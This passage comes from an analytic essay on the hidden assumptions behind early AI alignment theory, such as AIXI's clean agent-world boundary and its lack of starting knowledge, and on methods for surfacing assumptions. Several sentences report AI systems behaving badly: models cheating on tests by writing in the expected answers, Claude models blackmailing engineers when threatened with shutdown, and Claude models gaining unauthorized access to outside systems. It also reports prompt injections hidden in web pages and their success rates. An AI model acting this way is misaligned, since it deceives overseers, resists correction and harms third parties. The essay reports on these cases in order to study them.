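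In reply to people who think such behaviour refutes his essay, Turner writes on his website, TurnTrout, that models caught cheating have almost always found an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. His 2022 claim was about a system that seeks reward for its own sake and would, for example, search for whatever input makes its reward mechanism give the highest score. By his original definition, a reward optimizer reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

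That definition suggests a more informative experiment, in which researchers could give an agent the same shortcut in runs it has good reason to believe are scored and in runs it has good reason to believe are not. If it cheated only in the scored runs, the score would be affecting its choices. If it cheated equally often in both, habit or carelessness would be a better explanation.

A low rate of cheating is ambiguous too. The model may respect the purpose of its tasks, or its developers may have trained away the kinds of cheating that people test for, as Anthropic did with blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about higher-stakes settings. Treating them as a warning is a sensible precaution, but whether the view is true depends on how far behaviour carries over between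 settings. In the Claude experiments, this varied greatly with how the model learned the behaviour.

### The boundary, once models could act

AIXI is cleanly separated from its world, so it cannot affect its own computation, and it has no successors. That separation is a fair approximation of an ordinary chatbot conversation, where nothing the user types changes the model's weights. It is a worse approximation when language models work as agents. OpenAI's agents now succeed at 79% of the tasks it gives them in monitoring training runs and 35% of those in launching them, so they act on the process that produces their successors.

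Text can also cross the boundary by changing the task a language model carries out. AIXI's equation does not allow this, because an observation can change what AIXI believes but never what it maximizes. A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so a sentence hidden in a web page can act as an instruction. Gray Swan also tests such attacks. Fakti.bg reports that they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

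The external measures developers use to contain agents have also failed at times. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

But the anvil problem, which first drew attention to the boundary between agent and environment, does not apply to language models in its original form. AIXI cannot represent its own end, whereas the Claude models that blackmailed engineers were responding to a threat of shutdown, and they had been trained on plenty of human writing about what that means. Demski and Garrabrant's question of how an agent should reason about itself is still open, but language models, like people, function without an answer.

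### A verdict on each premise

These verdicts apply to the language models of December 2026. A different kind of AI, or better tools for looking inside language models, could overturn them.

| Premise | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is a separate part | Failed | Finding one component that controls a model's aims in every context |
| Ability comes from searching over consequences | Unsettled: prediction supplied the broad ability, and training on results is adding to it | Finding out how networks choose their actions during long tasks |
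| Agent and world have a clean boundary | Partly held: fair for chatbots, poor for agents | Agents that hidden instructions cannot redirect and that have no part in training their successors |
| The system starts without human knowledge | Failed | A leading general AI that learns without human writing |
| Engineers specify the design | Failed as a forecast, unsettled as a recommendation | For the forecast, a leading AI whose behaviour engineers can work out from its design; for the recommendation, evidence on whether training can align systems more capable than people |

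## Why the checks found some assumptions and missed others

By 2003 Hutter had described two of AIXI's premises in print: that a clean boundary separates the agent from its world, and that the agent starts without human knowledge. Alignment researchers spent years trying to do without the boundary, but they hardly discussed starting knowledge until language models had shown that premise to be wrong. The other three premises got more discussion than starting knowledge but less than the boundary. In 2016 reviewers disputed whether engineers would specify an AI's design, and in 2018 and 2019 critics questioned the separate goal and the search over consequences.

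Any explanation of this record has to account for the contrast between the boundary and starting knowledge. There are only seven cases, and the same few people appear in several of them, so almost any explanation will fit some. A case that contradicts an explanation therefore deserves more weight than several that fit it.

### Notation and the demand for mathematics

What theorists could vary in their notation is a poor guide to which problems they noticed. AIXItl has symbols for limits on computing power, and researchers discussed those limits constantly. But they also found the problem of a leaky boundary between agent and environment early, though the equation has no symbol for one. The notation does let a theorist vary the agent's starting knowledge, through the choice of universal computer, yet alignment researchers made little of that option. The notation may still have led researchers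 to certain repairs, such as the shorter reward period that Cohen and colleagues proposed.

Another obstacle was the demand that critics state their alternatives mathematically. When Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky to do this in 2012, Karnofsky proposed a tool built from AIXI's planner and so reintroduced most of that agent's architecture.

Critics of the boundary had an easier task. The anvil argument began as a blog comment with no rival theory behind it, and it worked because Yudkowsky could start from AIXI's own definition. The existing mathematics is enough to argue that an agent would break, but anyone who argues that AI won't be that kind of agent has to supply new mathematics or do without. This explains much about 2012, but not the later cases. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers for judgements rather than formalisms, and Drexler wrote mostly in prose. Even so, the advisers didn't mention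 starting knowledge as an assumption in their published reviews, and Drexler gave it only a supporting role.

### Shared vocabulary and claims of generality

People who argue in the same terms can disagree fiercely without questioning the assumptions behind those terms. Karnofsky's proposed tool AI shared most of its parts with the agents he was criticizing, and Bensinger's replacement for AIXI still optimized. Hibbard, arguing with Yudkowsky, offered the separation of motives from means as common ground.

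The philosopher Helen Longino explains why a group finds this hard to correct by itself. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. One of her examples is the chipped stones from early human sites. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while those who assumed women's gathering drove it took them for tools to collect and prepare plants. Studying the stones more closely wouldn't settle the matter, and a researcher whose colleagues all share her assumption may never find out she is making it.

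Longino therefore treats objectivity as something a community achieves. The community needs public places for criticism, members who change their views in response to it, some shared standards, and rough equality of intellectual authority. Early alignment research did well on the first condition, because anybody could post a criticism on LessWrong. It responded to criticism less consistently. Soares never answered Cannell's question about whether a theory of safe AI would cover artificial brains. The machine learning experts who thought the arguments plainly wrong saw no reason to write out why, so alignment researchers often had nothing to respond to.

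Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain which assumptions the checks missed. Drexler worked inside FHI and still questioned four of the five premises. Open Philanthropy's advisers used the vocabulary of machine learning but still missed the premise about starting knowledge. They pictured future AI as deep reinforcement learning systems, which mostly learned from rewards and knew little about people. An outsider's vocabulary helped people notice the premise that engineers specify the design, because the two fields disagreed about it, but didn't help them notice an assumption that both fields found natural.

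Claims that a theory would work for any architecture may also have made questions about architecture seem settled. Omohundro and Soares both made such claims, and a reader who accepts them has no reason to ask what the design will be. Soares's claim didn't stop outsiders from asking, since Cannell challenged it in the comments on Soares's essay and the advisers raised similar doubts a year later. It may have stopped insiders, but none of the cases includes a researcher who reported leaving a question alone for this reason, which would be the best evidence.

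### Nothing to compare with

The checks may have caught the assumption about the boundary but missed the one about starting knowledge because people notice an assumption mainly when they meet something that violates it. Everyone who read about AIXI's boundary was a counterexample to it, since they reasoned with a brain that could be damaged. By 2016 deep learning had produced impressive systems that nobody had designed in detail, and MIRI cited that progress when it began its second agenda. But no machine had acquired broad abilities from human writing until about 2020.

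This is the best of the five explanations, though it has exceptions. Comparisons were available for starting knowledge. Children learn much of what they know from other people, and Cannell used children as an example in 2015. Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, was already a model of a system that could learn from a library. Available comparisons also didn't always persuade people. Karnofsky offered Google Maps as a comparison, and Yudkowsky answered that it was far too simple to be informative about powerful AI. Apparently a rival system has to be impressive as well as different to change minds. That makes the explanation less useful to anyone hoping to do better, because a rival that impressive has already refuted the premise.

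Even knowing about an alternative doesn't always help people notice an assumption. In a recent online argument, a critic gave two examples of unrealistic assumptions in agent foundations: infinite computing power and a strict boundary between an AI's decisions and the outside world. A defender replied that machine learning theory relies on both, and that agent foundations researchers had done the most to remove the boundary. The critic was writing after language models had arrived, but both examples were assumptions the field itself had identified long before.

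### Seen and dismissed

Researchers may have seen the premises and decided that these didn't matter, rather than overlooking them as all five explanations assume. The record supports this for the fifth premise, since Soares described a big trained neural network as a possible answer but wanted people to build something else. There is also support for it in the case of the boundary, at least for Hutter, and of the difference between behaving like a maximizer and containing a utility function, which Yudkowsky explained carefully in 2017.

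Researchers who dismiss an assumption usually give reasons, which helps to distinguish dismissal from oversight. In the case of starting knowledge, Hutter gave some, such as that people could give AIXI what they know in its first observation. Soares also remembered people saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia. These remarks are about whether an AI could acquire human knowledge, not whether most of its ability might come from that knowledge or whether it might understand people before it could do much else. Researchers had seen the premise more clearly than what would follow if it were false.

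People can also lose sight of an assumption they once recognized. At the research organization RAND, James Dewar developed a method for finding the assumptions in military plans. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, he writes that an organization that carries out a plan successfully may forget the assumptions that made it work, as they become part of its standard procedures and culture, and that they eventually become hard to challenge because everyone accepts them. Something similar may have happened with AIXI. Hutter discussed the agent's starting knowledge when he introduced the theory. But a later reader could learn the equation, and argue about reward buttons and anvils, without reading that discussion, so both sides in the dispute may be right about different people.

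### What the rest of AI expected

We can't put much of the blame on idealized agents if people who never used them made the same mistake. The harm done by a formalism is how much it lowered people's chance of foreseeing language models. If that chance was close to zero without the formalism, the formalism did little harm.

The rest of AI research is the nearest thing to a comparison group. In 2008 mainstream researchers saw little potential in deep learning, and around 2019 many still expected general agents to come from simulated worlds. Open Philanthropy's four advisers are a more specific test. Two of them, Olah and Amodei, had worked on deep learning at Google, and Amodei later helped lead the development of GPT-3. In 2016 all four were better placed than almost anyone to imagine a different route to AI. In their reviews, they were right that training would matter, but they didn't discuss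 what knowledge a system would start with.

The fact that none of the four people mentioned the premise about starting knowledge is weak evidence that the idea was rare among deep learning researchers. Even if one researcher in five would have thought to mention it, the chance that none of four would do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Open Philanthropy had also asked them about papers on logic, which gave them little reason to bring it up.

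The four advisers had a strong consensus that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI came soon through deep learning. If each adviser is right about such questions 70% of the time and they judge independently, all four are about 30 times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one, because (0.7/0.3)⁴ is about 30. If all four rely on the same line of reasoning, the ratio is only 7 to 3. They had recently written a paper together on a rival approach, so the true ratio is probably closer to the lower figure. Their expertise makes the verdict worth taking seriously, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

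The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to expect such failures everywhere. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues from the history of science that it often isn't. His main examples are the nineteenth-century theories of heredity developed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Each of them failed to think of serious alternatives to his own theory, including some that the evidence of the time supported about as well and that later biologists adopted.

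In terms of probability, for any hypothesis H on a list of candidates,

P(H) = P(H | the truth is on the list) × P(the truth is on the list)

Suppose a researcher in 2010 considered hand-built agents, evolved programs and copied human brains, and gave hand-built agents an 80% chance of coming first, assuming one of the three would. If there was only a 50% chance that the right answer was on the list, the overall probability of hand-built agents was 40%. The numbers are invented, but it is easy to leave out the chance that the list is incomplete, because nobody can describe the missing options.

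Stanford's argument supports the defenders of the old models in one respect. If nobody can list the possible kinds of AI, it makes sense to look for results that hold for all of them. This was roughly Soares's reason for doing general theory. The plan failed where the theory, though meant to be general, relied on assumptions of its own.

The defence also excuses only the failure to forecast language models, which AI researchers generally shared. Alignment researchers could have asked what would change if an AI started with human knowledge, even if they didn't expect anyone to build one. They specialised in unlikely possibilities, and theorists already asked similar questions about Jupiter-sized computers. AIXI's users were in some ways better equipped to ask than other AI researchers, because they already had Solomonoff induction.

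### How hindsight changes the picture

Anyone who judges these researchers today already knows what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how strongly this knowledge affects judgement. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while students whose account also said that the British had won gave it about 57%. Telling students instead that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from about 21% to 38%.

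In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still too high, because knowing the outcome had changed how they understood the account and they couldn't undo the change. Hindsight leads even experts to exaggerate what they would have known if they had needed to make the prediction themselves, according to a National Academies chapter that cites Fischhoff's work.

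Fischhoff's students read brief accounts of unfamiliar events, so his figures don't transfer directly to a dispute with millions of words of evidence. But hindsight bias can still make the missing question look obvious to a reader of old forum posts, and make a few old remarks look prophetic. Cannell's comments from 2015 now stand out because he talked about learned values and imitation. A modern reader is much less likely to notice that he also expected future programmers to know in detail what their neural networks were doing.

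Hindsight also affects which assumptions people put on the list. Someone searching after 2022 for the hidden assumptions of early alignment research will naturally pick the ones that language models violated. An assumption that holds for both AIXI and language models won't attract attention, even if the next kind of AI violates it.

Records from before the outcome partly protect against hindsight. Soares wrote down his forecasts of the reviews in 2016, and Dewey published his credences in 2017, so nobody has to reconstruct what either of them expected. How much people wrote about each premise at the time is a similar record. Long before GPT-3, people had written papers and dialogues about the boundary and proposed repairs for it, but they had written almost nothing comparable about starting knowledge. Hindsight is a good reason to blame researchers less for the omission, but it doesn't account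 for the contrast.

### Lists of assumptions

Other fields have tried to find hidden assumptions with deliberate procedures. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out the method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. A planner does the following:

1. List the important assumptions behind a plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
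2. Work out which of them could fail within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, to make an assumption more likely to hold, or less likely if its failure would be welcome.
5. Take hedging actions, to prepare for its failure.

Step 1 is the hard one, because many assumptions are implicit. When Dewar and colleagues studied a proposed Army doctrine, they and its developers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which had been implicit. The researchers looked for choices that made sense only if the world had some particular feature, and for failures the plan didn't provide for. For example, the doctrine relied on American long-range weapons and didn't discuss what to do if they proved ineffective. The RAND report prints a sample of nine assumptions, and the researchers thought only the implicit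 ones were arguably important by their definition.

MIRI took something like the method's later steps without using the method itself. Progress in deep learning served as a signpost, and the 2016 machine learning agenda was a hedge against the possibility that trained systems would come first. Soares also planned a shaping action, basic research that he hoped could change which kind of AI people built. For the assumption about starting knowledge, a suitable signpost would have been a system that could answer questions on many subjects after learning mainly from text. Nobody was watching for such a system because the assumption had never been listed.

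Dewar later recommended showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contained every important assumption the planners could think of. This invites them to point out something that seems too obvious to mention, and he reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions turn up this way. Cottier and Shah's diagram of disagreements was similar in spirit, but it left out premises that seemed uncontroversial, which are the ones outsiders would be most useful for finding.

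The evidence that the procedure works is thin. Dewar writes that a typical application finds at least one or two important implicit assumptions, sometimes to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, one company's plans assumed that the economy would keep booming, and the market turned before the company had finished considering the alternative. But he acknowledges that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count. In 1993, he and his colleagues had proposed judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful. Planners can tell whether the method found something, but not how much it missed.

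American intelligence agencies use a related technique, the key assumptions check, but have done little to evaluate it. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) examined 63 intelligence publications and found signs of any structured technique in only 18. One CIA paper relied mainly on an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they considered the evidence for and against it, what would follow if it were wrong, and whether it had once been true but no longer was. Artner and colleagues thought the result was good analysis. They also thought a memo from another agency depended on one questionable assumption and would have benefited from a check. These are three readers' opinions of a small sample, and the study did not compare similar papers written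 with and without the technique.

The dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, a third of whom said they never used structured techniques. It also reviewed research on 12 of the techniques, using a sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three. The key assumptions check was not one of the three. A checklist might have helped alignment researchers, but nobody has shown that such lists reliably uncover what a group takes for granted.

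### Real and pretended dissent

Groups that want criticism often appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the majority whatever she believes. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with real dissenters. In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person by choosing one of eight ranges, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000.

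The arguments each participant saw on her screen were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for high compensation because she believed in it. In others, she made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view.

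*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, in which groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. This time there were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to agree with it. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissent was sincere rather than role-played. Even a devil's advocate known to believe her own case didn't have this effect.

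Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People in a group tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start resisted this tendency better than groups that used a devil's advocate. But devil's advocacy is one of the three techniques for which the dissertation on intelligence analysis found good evidence. It may help with only some tasks, and it can be better than no criticism but worse than a real opponent.

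Alignment research had both kinds of criticism. Bensinger invented Xia, who defends AIXI in his dialogue, so she could raise only objections he had thought of. Karnofsky, Cannell and the Open Philanthropy advisers meant what they wrote, and if the experiments are a guide, their sincerity is one reason their criticisms were productive. But Nemeth's groups disagreed about the question they were discussing, while Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would act and both expected engineers to specify its design. Because Karnofsky shared that premise, his criticism couldn't directly challenge it, even though it was sincere.

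She might still help indirectly, because Nemeth found that dissent makes people think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong. The 2012 argument led Yudkowsky to examine parts of a tool that Karnofsky had left unexplained, such as how it would model the world, but it didn't lead either of them to ask whether a machine could learn most of that model by reading.

### A premise proposed in 2025

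People are still looking for hidden assumptions in alignment research. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, claim to have found one that they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Leibo and colleagues consider the axiom doubtful and optional, and say it often goes unstated.

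Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption that people will eventually agree to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians who replaced that postulate got different but consistent geometries, which suit different surfaces. Leibo and colleagues likewise assume instead that people will go on disagreeing. Under that assumption, AI developers should ask how people with different values can live together, rather than look for one set of human values. In practice, an AI would follow the norms of the setting it was working in, communities could adapt it to their needs, and several overlapping authorities would govern it.

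Leibo and colleagues' main example of the old view is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". They read this proposal as treating present disagreements as mistakes that better thinking would remove.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the proposal is to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, not to force agreement on them. Others pointed out that alignment researchers widely accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Someone who believes that intelligence and goals can vary independently can't also believe that all rational agents will come to have the same values. These researchers worry about how to give an AI human goals, rather than how to discover an objective morality for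 it to follow.

A defender of the paper replied that researchers may say they distinguish these two projects but still conflate them in practice. Whoever builds such an AI has to decide what counts as agreement, and will do so from within one culture, whose customs can look like universal principles. Another reader liked much of the proposal but thought some practices are atrocities that should be opposed even if a community considers them essential to its way of life.

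It is hard to argue that a field that accepts the orthogonality thesis assumes the axiom in its general form. The field more plausibly assumes a narrower version, about human beings reflecting under good conditions. Dewar's definition of an important assumption helps show where this version matters. If reflection left people as divided as they are now, a superintelligence following Yudkowsky's proposal would find few shared wishes to act on, so the proposal needs at least some convergence. Researchers trying to stop a model from blackmailing engineers or deceiving its users need much less convergence, because people already largely agree that a model shouldn't do these things.

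Quoting researchers can't easily show whether they hold an assumption that they supposedly never state. It is easier to investigate whether the assumption is true. Leibo and colleagues call this an empirical question and cite research in which disagreements persisted despite more education, information and time to think. Those studies are evidence against quick agreement under ordinary conditions, but Yudkowsky's proposal concerns people who know and understand far more than any participant in an experiment.
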